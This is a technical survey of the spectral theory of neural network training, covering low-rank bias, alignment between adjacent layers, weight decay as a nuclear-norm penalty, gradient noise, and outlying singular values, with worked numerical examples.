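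If these equal modes also start at exactly the same size, they stay equal throughout training, so the nonzero part of the weight spectrum is flat even though the curvature is very uneven. Depth amplifies differences between singular values but doesn't create them, so unequal singular values in a trained linear network must come from unequal modes in the data or unequal starting weights.

### Learning one direction at a time

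Smaller starting weights separate the modes further. If both modes in the two-layer example start at 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the weak mode stands at 0.0014 rather than 0.043 when the strong one reaches 2. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, studied what happens as the starting weights shrink to zero. They write W as UUᵀ, where U is square and its rank is unrestricted, and allow any smooth convex loss on W. In the limit, gradient flow follows a procedure that they name greedy low-rank learning:

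1. Start from W = 0, find the direction in which adding a little weight lowers the loss fastest, and add a tiny amount of it.
2. Run gradient descent among matrices of rank 1 until it stops.
3. If adding a new direction could still lower the loss, add a tiny amount of the best one and continue among matrices of rank 2, letting the earlier direction change as well.
4. Repeat with one more direction each time until no addition helps.

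Gradient flow limits the rank of W without an explicit constraint. This happens because the gradient with respect to W hardly changes while W is close to zero, so each direction grows exponentially at its own fixed rate. By the time W is large enough to change the gradient, the fastest-growing direction is so much larger than the others that W has almost exactly rank 1. Gradient flow then approaches a point that minimizes the loss among rank-1 matrices but not among all matrices, and it stays near that point while the next direction grows exponentially from a very small size.

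The proof requires a unique fastest-growing direction at each stage, and further technical conditions at stages after the first. Li and colleagues checked the prediction on a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3 with 30% of its entries visible. The smaller they made the starting weights, the more closely gradient descent followed the path of the greedy procedure. Their analysis of three or more layers covers special starting weights and at least the early part of training. It suggests that products of more layers show the effect without needing such small starting weights. This matters because ordinary networks don't start near zero, and Yunis and colleagues list near-zero initialization among the theory's impractical assumptions.

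*Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for attention heads. The proof covers the case where all query, key, value and output matrices are diagonal and are the only weights trained, starting from very small values. Each diagonal entry of a QK or OV matrix is then a product of two weights, which grow like a and b above. Training goes through long plateaus separated by quick drops in the loss, and at each drop the rank of one head's QK or OV matrix increases by at most one. Each plateau lasts for a time proportional to ln(1/α), where α is the size of the starting weights.

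This theorem allows only smooth nonlinear functions and assumes that no two entries become active at once. It also excludes losses that keep falling as the weights grow without limit, such as the standard loss for classifiers and language models. Boix-Adserà and colleagues therefore tested ordinary training, with full matrices, default starting weights and Adam, the optimizer that AdamW refines. They trained image transformers on three photograph datasets and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, and measured the stable rank of the *change* in each head's matrices since the start. It rose gradually and stayed low compared with the rank of the initial matrices. The full spectra that they plot for one image dataset are also concentrated in a few directions, whereas a low stable rank alone would allow many weak ones. When they scaled down the starting weights of an image transformer, the learned change had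 an even lower rank.

Rising rank seems to contradict the rank compression that researchers report in many trained networks, partly because the two results use different measures. In the theorems about rising rank, rank means the number of directions that have reached a non-negligible size. Effective rank ignores overall size, so it is already high for a tiny random matrix. In the example with targets 4 and 1, the number of singular values above 0.5 goes from 0 to 1 to 2, while effective rank goes from 2 to 1.10 to 1.65.

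The result also depends on whether one measures the whole trained matrix or only the learned change. The trained matrix is the sum of its starting value and the change, and its effective rank can fall while that of the change rises. For example, suppose training starts from a 100-by-100 identity matrix and adds 10 to the first diagonal entry, then later 5 to the second. The effective rank of the change rises from 1 to 1.89, but that of the whole matrix falls from 100 to 86.5 and then to 83.3. If weight decay also shrinks the starting part, the whole matrix moves closer to the learned change and its effective rank falls further.

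This also explains how trained weights can be far from low-rank even though training made a low-rank change. Yu and Wu found that the weights of trained transformers were not low-rank, and Boix-Adserà and colleagues point out that the starting weights may account for this. Seeing the gradual rise in a real network requires the initial checkpoint as well as later ones.

### Why no norm explains the bias

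A preference for small matrices does not fully explain how gradient descent behaves. In 2017, Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent on a product of two matrices, with small enough steps and starting weights, finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. The nuclear norm is one measure of a matrix's size, and minimizing it often yields a low-rank matrix.

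Some evidence supports this view. Arora and colleagues proved that for one restricted class of tasks, gradient flow from infinitesimally small starting weights minimizes the nuclear norm at any depth. And when a network is trained on many entries of a low-rank matrix, the solution of lowest rank is also the solution of smallest nuclear norm, so experiments can't distinguish the two explanations. With fewer entries the solutions differ, and Arora and colleagues found that gradient descent then reached a lower effective rank and a larger nuclear norm than the solution of smallest nuclear norm. These differences were greater in deeper networks.

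Li and colleagues then refuted the conjecture with a 4-by-4 matrix in which six entries are known, each equal to 1 or 100. The completion with the smallest nuclear norm, 400, has rank 2, while another completion has rank 1 and a nuclear norm of 20,002. As the starting weights shrink toward zero, the solution found by gradient flow approaches the rank-1 completion.

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, proved that for some matrix completion tasks, no norm explains which solution the network finds. For example, suppose a 2-by-2 matrix has rows (x, 1) and (1, 0), and the network is trained on every entry except x. Setting x = 0 gives singular values of 1 and 1, and an effective rank of 2. Setting x = 100 gives singular values of about 100 and 0.01, and an effective rank of 1.001. Bringing the effective rank close to 1 therefore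 requires a large x, which makes the norm large.

Under gradient flow, the starting point can force x to become large. When W is a product of two or more matrices, a singular value slows as it approaches zero and never reaches it, so the determinant of W can't change sign during training. Any W that fits the three visible entries exactly has determinant −1, so a W that starts with a positive determinant can approach a perfect fit but never reach it. Once the two visible entries with target 1 are correct and the lower-right entry is within 0.01 of zero, x must exceed 100 in size to keep the determinant positive. As the loss goes to zero, the size of x goes to infinity, and so does every norm of W.

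Razin and Cohen also replace the exact zero with a small number ε, to address the objection that infinite solutions are an artefact of that zero. The limits of their lower bounds are then finite, but for any given norm and any factor, they can choose ε so that gradient flow ends with a norm larger than necessary by at least that factor.

Razin and Cohen's result rules out a single norm as the explanation for every task, though a norm may still describe the outcome in particular tasks. They conjectured that rank explains the outcome better. The greedy procedure of Li and colleagues supports this conjecture, but the proof covers only products of matrices, with no nonlinear functions and with starting weights that approach zero.

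## Alignment between adjacent layers: theorems and measurements

The growth equations for linear networks assume balancedness, a condition that forces adjacent layers to share singular directions. One can therefore look for it in real networks. In a linear network, gradient flow preserves balancedness, and weight decay can produce it from an unbalanced start.

### A difference that gradient flow conserves

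Let B be one weight matrix of a linear network and C the next. If P is the product of all later matrices and Q the product of all earlier ones, the network computes W = PCBQ. Write K for Pᵀ ∇ℓ(W) Qᵀ. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is CᵀK with respect to B and KBᵀ with respect to C, so gradient flow follows

dB/dt = −CᵀK

dC/dt = −KBᵀ

Balancedness is the condition BBᵀ = CᵀC, and its two sides change at the rates

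d(BBᵀ)/dt = −CᵀKBᵀ − BKᵀC

d(CᵀC)/dt = −BKᵀC − CᵀKBᵀ

The right-hand sides are equal, so the imbalance Δ = CᵀC − BBᵀ never changes. With one weight per layer, this is the earlier rule that a² − b² stays constant. The result holds for any data and any differentiable loss.

Now suppose the imbalance is zero. If B has output directions U and singular values Σ, and C has input directions V′ and singular values Σ′, then

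UΣ²Uᵀ = BBᵀ = CᵀC = V′Σ′²V′ᵀ

This matrix stretches each column of U and each column of V′ without turning it. When the stretch factors all differ, a symmetric matrix has only one such set of directions, apart from signs. The output directions of B are therefore the input directions of C, and both matrices have the same singular values. If two singular values are equal, the layers only have to share the plane that their two directions span.

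Layers can be aligned without being balanced. If B is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, and C is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, their singular vectors match, but the first diagonal entry of the imbalance is 5.

Weight decay adds −λB to the first equation of the flow and −λC to the second. The extra terms change BBᵀ at the rate −2λBBᵀ and CᵀC at the rate −2λCᵀC, which gives

dΔ/dt = −2λΔ, so Δ(t) = e^(−2λt) Δ(0)

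Weight decay shrinks the imbalance between BBᵀ and CᵀC exponentially, whatever the starting weights, but it shrinks the two matrices themselves at the same rate wherever the gradient does not rebuild them. The imbalance therefore becomes small relative to the weights only along directions where the gradient maintains the weights, so one would expect alignment mainly in the top singular vectors.

Weight decay also favours balance and alignment between two layers, by a second argument that doesn't involve gradient flow. Radhakrishnan, Nichani and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Alignment in Deep Linear Neural Networks* that among all pairs B and C with a given product CB, a balanced and aligned pair has the smallest sum of squared weights, which is the quantity weight decay penalizes.

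### When the layers must align

Without weight decay, the imbalance stays fixed but matters less as the weights grow. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, used this to prove that layers align in the limit of long training. Their theorem covers linear networks of any depth with a single output, trained to tell two classes apart. It requires the following:

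- Some linear function classifies every training example correctly.
- The loss keeps falling towards zero as the margin grows but never reaches it, like the logistic loss that is standard for classifiers.
- The starting weights have a nonzero gradient and a loss no higher than that of a network that always outputs zero.

Under gradient flow, the loss then goes to zero and the size of every weight matrix goes to infinity. Each matrix, divided by its size, approaches a matrix of rank 1, and the overlap between its output direction and the next layer's input direction approaches 1. Ji and Telgarsky also give a bound on the way there:

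(overlap)² ≥ 1 − c/‖C‖²

where ‖C‖ is the spectral norm of the later matrix and c depends only on the starting weights. If c is 10, the squared overlap is at least 0.9 once the spectral norm reaches 10, and at least 0.999 once it reaches 100.

The ranks fall to 1 because the network has a single output. The last matrix is a single row, which has rank 1. A balanced neighbour must have the same nonzero singular values, so it also has rank 1, and the same argument applies to each earlier layer. For the logistic loss, under a further condition on the data, the first layer's input direction also converges to that of the classifier with the largest margin. Ji and Telgarsky extend the results to gradient descent with suitably decreasing step sizes.

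The theorem requires separable classes, but the labels can be arbitrary. If the training inputs are linearly independent, which is typical when there are more input features than examples, a linear function can separate them under any labelling. The layers then align even on random labels. In this setting, alignment shows that a network has fitted its training data, but not that it will generalize.

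### Limits in linear networks

With several outputs, alignment depends on the data. Radhakrishnan and colleagues asked when a linear network can start aligned, keep the same singular directions at every step of gradient descent and reach zero training error. For networks with at least three square layers and a squared loss, they proved that this is possible exactly when there are orthogonal matrices U and V that make both

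UᵀYXᵀV and VᵀXXᵀV

diagonal, where the columns of X are the training inputs and the columns of Y the targets. In other words, the correlations among the inputs and the correlations between inputs and targets must share their input directions. The whitened inputs of Saxe and colleagues meet this condition, as do networks that learn to reproduce their own inputs. Generic data do not. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained initially aligned networks on random data or on 256 images of handwritten digits, the alignment did not last.

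This is consistent with the conservation law, which holds for any data but preserves balancedness rather than alignment. Under gradient flow, balanced layers stay aligned with each other even as their shared directions rotate, but the definition of alignment used by Radhakrishnan and colleagues excludes such rotation. The law does not guarantee that layers that start aligned but unbalanced will stay aligned. The growth equations of Saxe and colleagues require fixed directions, whereas the depth equation of Arora and colleagues allows them to rotate.

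Alignment is more restricted when the layers have constrained structure. A convolutional layer applies one small filter at every position of an image, so its full matrix has very few adjustable numbers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved that if k-by-k layers have fewer than k − 1 adjustable numbers each, and there are at least k generic training examples, no network that fits the data perfectly is aligned unless all its layers multiply their input by a constant. For example, a 3-by-3 filter has nine adjustable numbers and a 4-by-4 image has 16 pixels, so a linear convolutional network that reproduces 16 or more generic images of this size can't be aligned, apart from that exception.

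The theorem applies to the matrix that maps a layer's whole input image to its whole output image. Yunis and colleagues decompose the table of filter weights, which maps a small patch of the input to a single position in the output, so the theorem doesn't rule out alignment in their measurements.

### Measurements in trained networks

Yunis and colleagues measured inter-layer alignment in four kinds of network: VGG-16, which classifies small photographs; a UNet that generates handwritten digits; an LSTM that transcribes speech; and a 12-layer Transformer language model. None of them was aligned at the start. Soon after training began, the top singular vectors became slightly aligned, and then the alignment became more diffuse. In the LSTM, this weak alignment appeared around the first pass through the training data. The Transformer also showed bands across its layers, which Yunis and colleagues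 attribute to alignment between query and key matrices.

They then varied the weight decay coefficient from 0 to 0.1 for VGG-16 and from 0 to 10 for the other networks. Strong weight decay raised the highest alignment values, but only the Transformer with the strongest decay became clearly aligned. Its alignment even extended across the nonlinear function between the two matrices of each MLP block.

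The linear theory explains part of this. At the Transformer's peak learning rate of 0.0006, weight decay alone would halve the imbalance about every 5,800 steps with the usual coefficient of 0.1, but about every 58 steps with a coefficient of 10. At the learning rate of 0.0003 used for the UNet and the LSTM, a coefficient of 10 would still halve the imbalance about every 116 steps, yet neither network aligned clearly. Excessive decay also drives all of a network's weights towards zero, and the decay strength at which this happens varies between architectures, so results at the strongest settings may not be comparable.

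In larger language models, the alignment between adjacent layers is mostly confined to one direction. Yunis examined checkpoints of Pythia, a public family of models, at sizes from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the layer he compared across sizes, only the top singular vectors aligned, and this happened much later in the largest model. The average alignment over the top ten directions was higher in the larger models, but Yunis suggests this may be partly because random directions overlap less in higher dimensions, which makes the signal cleaner.

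Yunis also varied the size of the starting weights and the learning rate of an MLP that classifies photographs. Smaller starting weights gave slightly stronger alignment, as the linear theory predicts. The effect of the learning rate is unclear because Yunis writes in one place that alignment was strongest at the middle rate of 0.01, and in another that it increased up to the highest rate of 0.1. Ghosh and colleagues proved in 2025 that a large enough learning rate can produce balancedness in deep linear networks.

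Alignment can also depend on the softmax temperature, the number by which a classifier's outputs are divided before the softmax function converts them to probabilities. *Unpacking Softmax* (2025) reports negligible alignment in an ordinary MLP classifier, but significant alignment early in training at a high temperature. The alignment began in the dominant singular vectors and spread slowly, and it was still concentrated there after 50 passes through the data. A residual network showed a similar but less sharp contrast. At a high temperature, the outputs must be larger to give the same probabilities, so this could be another case in which alignment accompanies growing weights. However, the measure compares each layer's weights with the network's activations rather than with the adjacent weights, so computing it requires data.

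### Nonlinear functions, residual connections and normalization

The conservation law depends on the equality Cᵀ(KBᵀ) = (CᵀK)Bᵀ, in which the factors in brackets are the gradients of C and B. A nonlinear function between B and C breaks it in most entries. Take a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which set negative values to zero, and leave out the added constants. For one training example, let zⱼ be the input to hidden unit j, let sⱼ be 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, and let eⱼ be the rate at which the loss changes with the unit's output. The entries in row j and column k are now

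left side: eⱼ sₖ zₖ

right side: sⱼ eⱼ zₖ

These entries agree when j = k, so gradient flow still conserves one number for each hidden unit, the sum of its squared outgoing weights minus the sum of its squared incoming weights. For two different units, the entries are guaranteed to agree only if both units are active on the same training examples. The off-diagonal entries of the imbalance help determine the singular directions. The gradient generally keeps changing these off-diagonal entries, so weight decay can't simply remove them.

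*A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training* uses this rule to predict which layers will align. With weight decay, adjacent layers align where the units between them switch on and off together. The paper tests this prediction on three pairs of layers in five-layer ReLU networks that learned modular addition. To show why alignment matters for training, it also makes a small change to the stable rank of one layer in copies of a network, then trains the copies alongside the original. When two adjacent layers were better aligned, changing either one had a larger effect on the other. This held throughout training with noisy gradient descent, but with AdamW only while the alignment was forming.

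Gradient flow doesn't preserve even the per-unit differences when the nonlinear function is smooth, as in the UNet. Normalization can also make these differences change. VGG-16 rescales each unit's values to a standard spread, so doubling all of a unit's incoming weights doesn't change the network's output. The gradient then has no component along those weights, so gradient flow keeps their sum of squares fixed while the outgoing weights can grow.

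Residual connections change which matrices the law applies to. If adjacent linear layers with weights B and C each add their output to their input, they multiply their inputs by I + B and I + C, where I is the identity matrix. Gradient flow conserves the imbalance between I + B and I + C, which barely constrains the singular vectors of B and C. Weight decay also no longer removes this imbalance exponentially, because it shrinks B and C but not I.

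The query and key matrices avoid these complications. In the Transformer of Yunis and colleagues, the attention scores depend on these matrices only through the product W_qᵀW_k, so within each head they behave like a two-layer linear network. Gradient flow conserves W_qW_qᵀ − W_kW_kᵀ, and weight decay shrinks it, even if the rest of the network is nonlinear. The value and output matrices also have no nonlinear function between them, so the same argument predicts that they align. However, Yunis and colleagues attribute the bands only to queries and keys. The conservation law does not hold exactly even for these pairs, because AdamW rescales the gradient of each weight separately.

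### True and random labels

The most interesting measurement for detecting generalization is Yunis and colleagues' comparison of networks trained on correct and random labels. They trained a four-layer MLP on each set of labels, with a constant learning rate and no weight decay, and it reached zero training error both times. With correct labels, the middle layers aligned and stayed aligned for the rest of training, whereas with random labels they later lost their alignment. Yunis later found similar but weaker contrasts in VGG-16 and the LSTM, although the LSTM could not fully memorize its random labels.

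Alignment appeared early in both MLPs, so its presence in an early checkpoint could not have distinguished them. The difference emerged later, and recognizing it would require a series of checkpoints or a comparison network. The linear theory doesn't predict this difference, because Ji and Telgarsky's theorem gives full alignment on any separable labels.

The overlap measure may exaggerate the contrast. Random labels left the middle layers with a higher effective rank, and a flatter spectrum usually has more closely spaced singular values. A small change in the weights can then rotate or reorder the singular vectors, so two almost perfectly balanced layers could have a low overlap. Measuring the imbalance relative to CᵀC and BBᵀ would avoid this problem. Yunis checked the full table of overlaps for an MLP trained on photographs and found little outside the diagonal, which makes reordering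 alone a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out mixing between singular vectors with similar singular values.

### Rank compression without alignment

In most of the networks that Yunis and colleagues studied, effective rank fell even though adjacent layers were barely aligned. The growth equation of Arora and colleagues describes the singular values of the product of all layers, and it applies to single layers only if the layers are balanced. Suppose two adjacent linear layers each have singular values 4 and 1, and an effective rank of 1.65. If they are aligned, their product has singular values 16 and 1 and an effective rank of 1.25. If the strong output direction of the first layer instead lines up with the weak input direction of the second, the product has singular values 4 and 4 and an effective rank of 2, so it isn't compressed even though both layers are.

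Misalignment also weakens the feedback between matching gains that drives the linear result, because it spreads the effect of a large gain over many directions in the other layers. Balancedness is sufficient but not necessary for large singular values to grow faster, so these measurements don't refute the linear theorems. But they mean that rank compression in an ordinary network isn't evidence for the linear mechanism, and that an explanation has to work even when the directions in adjacent layers are unrelated.

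## Theory of weight decay, gradient noise and outlying singular values

Weight decay can lower the rank of a matrix even when the starting weights are large. The theory is clearest for two matrices that a network multiplies together directly, such as the query and key matrices of an attention head. Random matrix theory describes how strong a learned direction must be before it stands out from the random bulk.

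### The cost of a singular value in a product

Suppose the loss depends on two matrices A and B only through their product W = AB, and weight decay adds the penalty (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²), where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A. If A and B are single numbers whose product is 4, the factors 4 and 1 give a penalty of (λ/2)(16 + 1) = 8.5λ, whereas 2 and 2 give only 4λ. In general, the penalty for a product σ is smallest when both factors equal √σ. This minimum is λσ, so it grows in proportion to σ, not σ².

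For matrices, the rule becomes

σ₁ + σ₂ + … ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)

where the σᵢ are the singular values of W. To prove it, let uᵢ and vᵢ be the singular vectors of W. Then σᵢ = uᵢᵀABvᵢ, which is the dot product of Aᵀuᵢ and Bvᵢ. A dot product is at most half the sum of the two squared lengths. Because the uᵢ are perpendicular, the squared lengths of the Aᵀuᵢ add up to at most ‖A‖², and the same holds for B. The two sides are equal when AᵀA = BBᵀ, which is balancedness.

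The left side is the nuclear norm of W, and penalizing it favours low rank because it can push small singular values all the way to zero. A penalty of λσ pulls σ down with constant force λ, which removes any direction that the gradient supports with a force weaker than λ. A penalty of (λ/2)σ² pulls with force λσ, which fades as σ shrinks, so even a barely useful direction keeps a small singular value.

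Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, worked this out for a two-layer linear network with whitened inputs. A mode with target strength s ends at s − λ if s is larger than λ, and otherwise at zero. If a single matrix replaces the product, the mode ends at s/(1 + λ), which is never zero. For λ = 0.5 and four modes, the result is:

| | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Mode 4 | Effective rank |
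|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target strength | 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.35 |
| Single matrix | 2.67 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 2.35 |
| Product of two matrices | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.46 |

Decay removes the third and fourth modes because their target strengths are below λ.

Kobayashi and colleagues proved that, for any differentiable loss, the local minima with weight decay on A and B correspond to the local minima with a nuclear-norm penalty on W, when W is restricted to the ranks that A and B allow. Under gradient flow, weight decay also removes the imbalance between A and B, so the gap between the two penalties shrinks exponentially as long as the weights stay bounded. Weight decay therefore pushes W towards low rank long before training converges.

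Razin and Cohen found that no norm explains the bias of gradient descent, but they studied training without weight decay. Weight decay on two factors adds a norm to the objective, the nuclear norm of their product. The solution with the smallest nuclear norm still may not have the lowest rank, as the 4-by-4 completion task showed.

### Decay in attention heads

The inequality applies to each head's OV matrix, and also to its QK matrix if the transformer has no rotary position embeddings. The exact theorems assume gradient flow or a penalized loss, but people train most transformers with AdamW. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore used AdamW to train a two-layer attention-only transformer to recall which token had followed a given token earlier in the input. The imbalance between the value and output matrices still vanished, and faster with stronger weight decay. The rank of their product also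 fell, as it did in small language and image transformers.

They also examined Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and found that the two sides of the inequality were almost equal in every head. This shows that decay on the factors amounts to a nuclear-norm penalty there, but not that decay has lowered the rank. Each query or key matrix in this model is 128 by 4,096, and even two random matrices of that shape with equal variance come within about 1% of equality. Llama 2 also uses rotary embeddings, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover its QK matrices.

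How far the rank falls depends on the strength of the decay. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that attention products are nearly full-rank at the usual coefficient of 0.1, and that the QK rank is about half as large at 1.0. But Kobayashi and colleagues saw a noticeable reduction at 0.1 in their models. So the theory reliably predicts that weight decay lowers the rank, but how much it does so has to be measured.

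### Decay and rank in nonlinear networks

The argument from products fails when there is a nonlinear function between two layers, so results for whole networks rely on other assumptions. *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network* (Galanti, Siegel and colleagues, 2022) bounds the rank of the weight matrices late in training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient from a small random batch of training examples. The bound applies to a general architecture and any differentiable loss.

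Unrolling the update rule shows why the batch size matters. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example is a column times a row, which has rank 1, so a batch of b examples gives a gradient of rank at most b. After T more steps, the weights are

W(t + T) = (1 − ηλ)ᵀ W(t) + (a combination of the last T gradients)

where the superscript T is a power. The second part has rank at most bT, and the first part fades. If the overall size of the weights has settled, W is therefore close to a matrix of rank bT. For ηλ = 0.01, the old weights fade to 10% in 230 steps. The bound is then 230 for batches of one example, but 7,360 for batches of 32, which exceeds the width of most layers. The bound also holds whatever the labels are, so it can't distinguish generalization from memorization.

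Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2023) studied the deep ReLU network with the smallest weights among all those that classify every training example with a margin of at least 1. They assumed that a shallower network with bounded weights can also fit the data. According to *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori, 2025), the harmonic mean over layers of √(stable rank) then approaches √2 as the depth grows, which corresponds to a stable rank of 2. The extra layers only have to pass on a number that may be positive or negative, which takes two ReLU units, one for each sign. The theorem applies to the network with the smallest weights and doesn't guarantee that training finds it.

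Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori assume instead that gradient descent with weight decay has reached a stationary point, where the pull of the decay exactly balances the gradient. The network must have a single output, and multiplying all its weights by a constant must multiply its output by a power of that constant. This excludes ordinary residual connections and softmax attention. In a linear network, every weight matrix then has rank 1. In a nonlinear network with K layers trained with the logistic loss, the average over layers of 1/√(stable rank) is at least

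(λe)^(1 − 1/K) e^(−1/K)

For three layers and λ = 0.0001, the strength used in most of their experiments, this lower bound is 0.003. But the bounded quantity is at least 0.1 for any matrix with 100 singular values, so the bound adds no information about such a matrix until λ reaches about 0.02.

Their experiments show a clearer effect than the bound does. In a small ReLU network trained on random inputs, stable rank fell as decay increased, even when the network misclassified many training examples, so low rank under strong decay doesn't show that a network has learned its task well. They also found that √(stable rank) was far below the matrix dimension in six public language models. However, a random 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has a √(stable rank) of only 32, so a value far below the dimension doesn't show that training lowered it.

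At a stationary point, where weight decay balances the gradient of the loss, the activations entering a layer also limit the rank of its weight matrix. The layer's gradient is a sum of column vectors, each multiplied by one example's activations as a row vector, so every row of the weight matrix must be a linear combination of those activations. If all training examples of a class produce the same activations, the rank can't exceed the number of classes. Zangrando and colleagues developed this connection in 2024 for nonlinear networks with weight decay. In their argument, which concerns only training examples, tighter clustering of activations within classes permits a closer low-rank approximation of the weight matrix.

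### Adding the weights of two networks

Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori use the same structure to explain why adding the weights of two separately trained networks sometimes gives a network that performs both tasks. In the first layer, each network's learned weights are weighted sums of its own training inputs. If the inputs of one task are perpendicular to those of the other, these weights give zero on the other task's inputs. The random starting weights give nonzero outputs on those inputs, but weight decay removes them.

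Their bound for the response of the trained first-layer matrix W(t) to an input x from the other task is

‖W(t)x‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ)ᵗ ‖W(0)x‖ + ε/λ

where ε is the largest dot product between x and the training inputs. At their settings of η = 1, λ = 0.0001 and 100,000 steps, the first term falls to 0.005% of its starting value. The second term is 10,000ε, so the bound is useful only for inputs that are very nearly perpendicular.

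In the experiments, the summed networks approached the performance of the originals when the tasks had perpendicular inputs, but not when the inputs overlapped or the decay was too weak. The stable rank of the weights had fallen by then, but the proof for the first layer uses only the directions of the weights, so two networks of fairly high rank could still merge if their input directions did not overlap.

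### Noise and the spreading of the bulk

Because SGD estimates each gradient from a few examples, its steps contain noise. Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *From SGD to Spectra*, modelled this noise as an independent random change to every entry of the matrix, equally large in all directions. Let W have m rows and n ≤ m columns, and let τ be the variance that the noise has added to each entry. Without any gradient, the average rate at which σₖ changes as τ grows is

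(m − n)/(2σₖ) + Σ σₖ/(σₖ² − σⱼ²)

where the sum runs over all other singular values. The published equation has the same form, but its constants give the wrong growth rate for a matrix with one column, so the constants here are corrected.

The sum makes singular values repel each other. In a 2-by-2 matrix with singular values 1.1 and 1.0, noise pushes the larger one up at a rate of 5.2 and the smaller one down at 4.8. If they are 2 and 1, the rates are only 0.67 and 0.33. This happens because noise mixes the two directions, which drives nearly equal singular values apart. For instance, adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries of the 2-by-2 identity matrix changes its singular values from 1 and 1 to 1.01 and 0.99.

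Olsen and colleagues regard this repulsion as the basic mechanism that creates structure in the spectrum. But it can't create structure from a random start, because adding independent Gaussian noise to a Gaussian random matrix produces another with larger entries. If the variance doubles, the band of singular values of a 512-by-128 matrix widens from 0.5–1.5 to 0.71–2.12. Every singular value grows by about the same factor, so effective rank and stable rank stay the same.

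They also derive a long-run distribution in which the density of singular values is proportional to

σ^((m − n + 1)/2) e^(−cσ²)

for a constant c, and they describe it as having a power-law tail. But the exponential factor falls faster than any power of σ, so the formula doesn't produce a heavy tail. The derivation also drops the repulsion. As a result, the singular values of a 512-by-128 matrix would vary by only about 5% around their mean, far less than in an untrained matrix.

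The experiments support the equation only for early training. Olsen and colleagues forecast the eight largest singular values of an MLP layer over 800 batches. The forecasts followed the measured values until about batch 300 and then deviated. They also depended on information from the gradients, so this agreement does not test the repulsion separately. The long-run distribution that Olsen and colleagues predicted had roughly the right shape but substantially underestimated the number of large singular values.

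Real gradient noise violates the main assumption, that noise is independent and equally strong in all directions. A batch of 32 examples gives a fully connected layer a gradient of rank at most 32, whereas noise of equal strength in all directions has full rank. Olsen and colleagues also found that the noise term correlated with the other terms of their equation, which independent noise would not do. They suggest that noise concentrated in the top singular directions explains much of the forecasting error.

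### When a learned direction becomes visible

Suppose training adds one direction to a random n-by-n matrix:

W = θuvᵀ + bR

Here θ is the strength of the learned direction, u and v have length one, and the entries of R are independent with variance 1/n. The random bulk ends at 2b. For a large matrix, the learned direction affects the largest singular value only when θ exceeds b, which is half the bulk edge. Below this threshold, the largest singular value stays at the edge of the bulk, and its singular vectors are unrelated to u and v. Above it, the largest singular value is θ + b²/θ, and the squared overlap between its output direction and u is 1 − b²/θ².

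For b = 1, this gives:

| Strength θ | Largest singular value | Squared overlap with u |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 2.03 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4.25 | 0.94 |

Mathematicians call this change the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition. A direction below the threshold may still be useful to the network. When θ = 0.9 and n = 1,000, the input v produces an output of about 0.9 along u, while the random part contributes about 0.03. A later layer that projects its input onto u could easily use this signal, even though the largest singular value of W does not reveal it. Subtracting the initial checkpoint would reveal the direction if training had left the random part unchanged.

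Weight decay can also make an outlier appear without further learning. Suppose the gradient keeps θ at 0.9 while decay halves the bulk to b = 0.5. The edge drops to 1, and the learned direction now produces an outlying singular value of 1.18, with a squared overlap of 0.69. The step at which an outlier appears therefore depends on how fast the bulk shrinks as well as on when the network learned the direction.

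### Learning rate and initial variance

Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, applied this threshold to training itself. In their simplest model, a single linear layer learns to imitate a target matrix uvᵀ from unlimited whitened data. With learning rate ε, the weights after t steps are

W(t) = (1 − ε)ᵗ W(0) + (1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ) uvᵀ

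The bulk shrinks here even without weight decay, because the data determine every direction. If W(0) is square and its entries have variance σ₀²/n, an outlier appears after the first step when ε exceeds σ₀/(1 + σ₀). That threshold is 0.2 for σ₀ = 0.25, 0.5 for σ₀ = 1 and 0.8 for σ₀ = 4.

Park and colleagues draw the outcomes as a phase diagram, with learning rate on one axis and initial variance on the other:

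- Below the threshold, the random bulk hides the target direction.
- Between the threshold and a learning rate of 1, an outlier aligned with the target stands out.
- Between 1 and 2, each step overshoots and the weights oscillate around the target. With a large initial variance, the bulk can hide the target direction again.
- Above 2, training diverges.

The first boundary moves during training. At a learning rate of 0.1, no outlier appears after one step, but one appears at step 7 for σ₀ = 1 and at step 16 for σ₀ = 4. In this model, any learning rate below 1 eventually produces an outlier. Limited data narrows the range of learning rates that produce an outlier after one step.

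Park and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer to estimate people's ages from photographs. Test error was low only in a central region of learning rates and initial variances. To look for learned directions without knowing the target, they compared the subspaces spanned by the top input directions of networks trained from different random starts. In the central region, these subspaces overlapped far more than random ones. Where the learning rate was too small, the overlap was only the chance level, k/D for k directions in D dimensions.

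This comparison needs no test data but requires several training runs. It can also mislead, because when the learning rate was somewhat too high, the networks' leading directions agreed even though the networks performed poorly. Their top directions resembled the main patterns of variation in the photographs rather than features specific to age. The exact calculation covers only linear networks trained by gradient descent. For networks with nonlinear functions or several layers, it covers only the first step and the first layer. It does not cover adaptive optimizers such as Adam.

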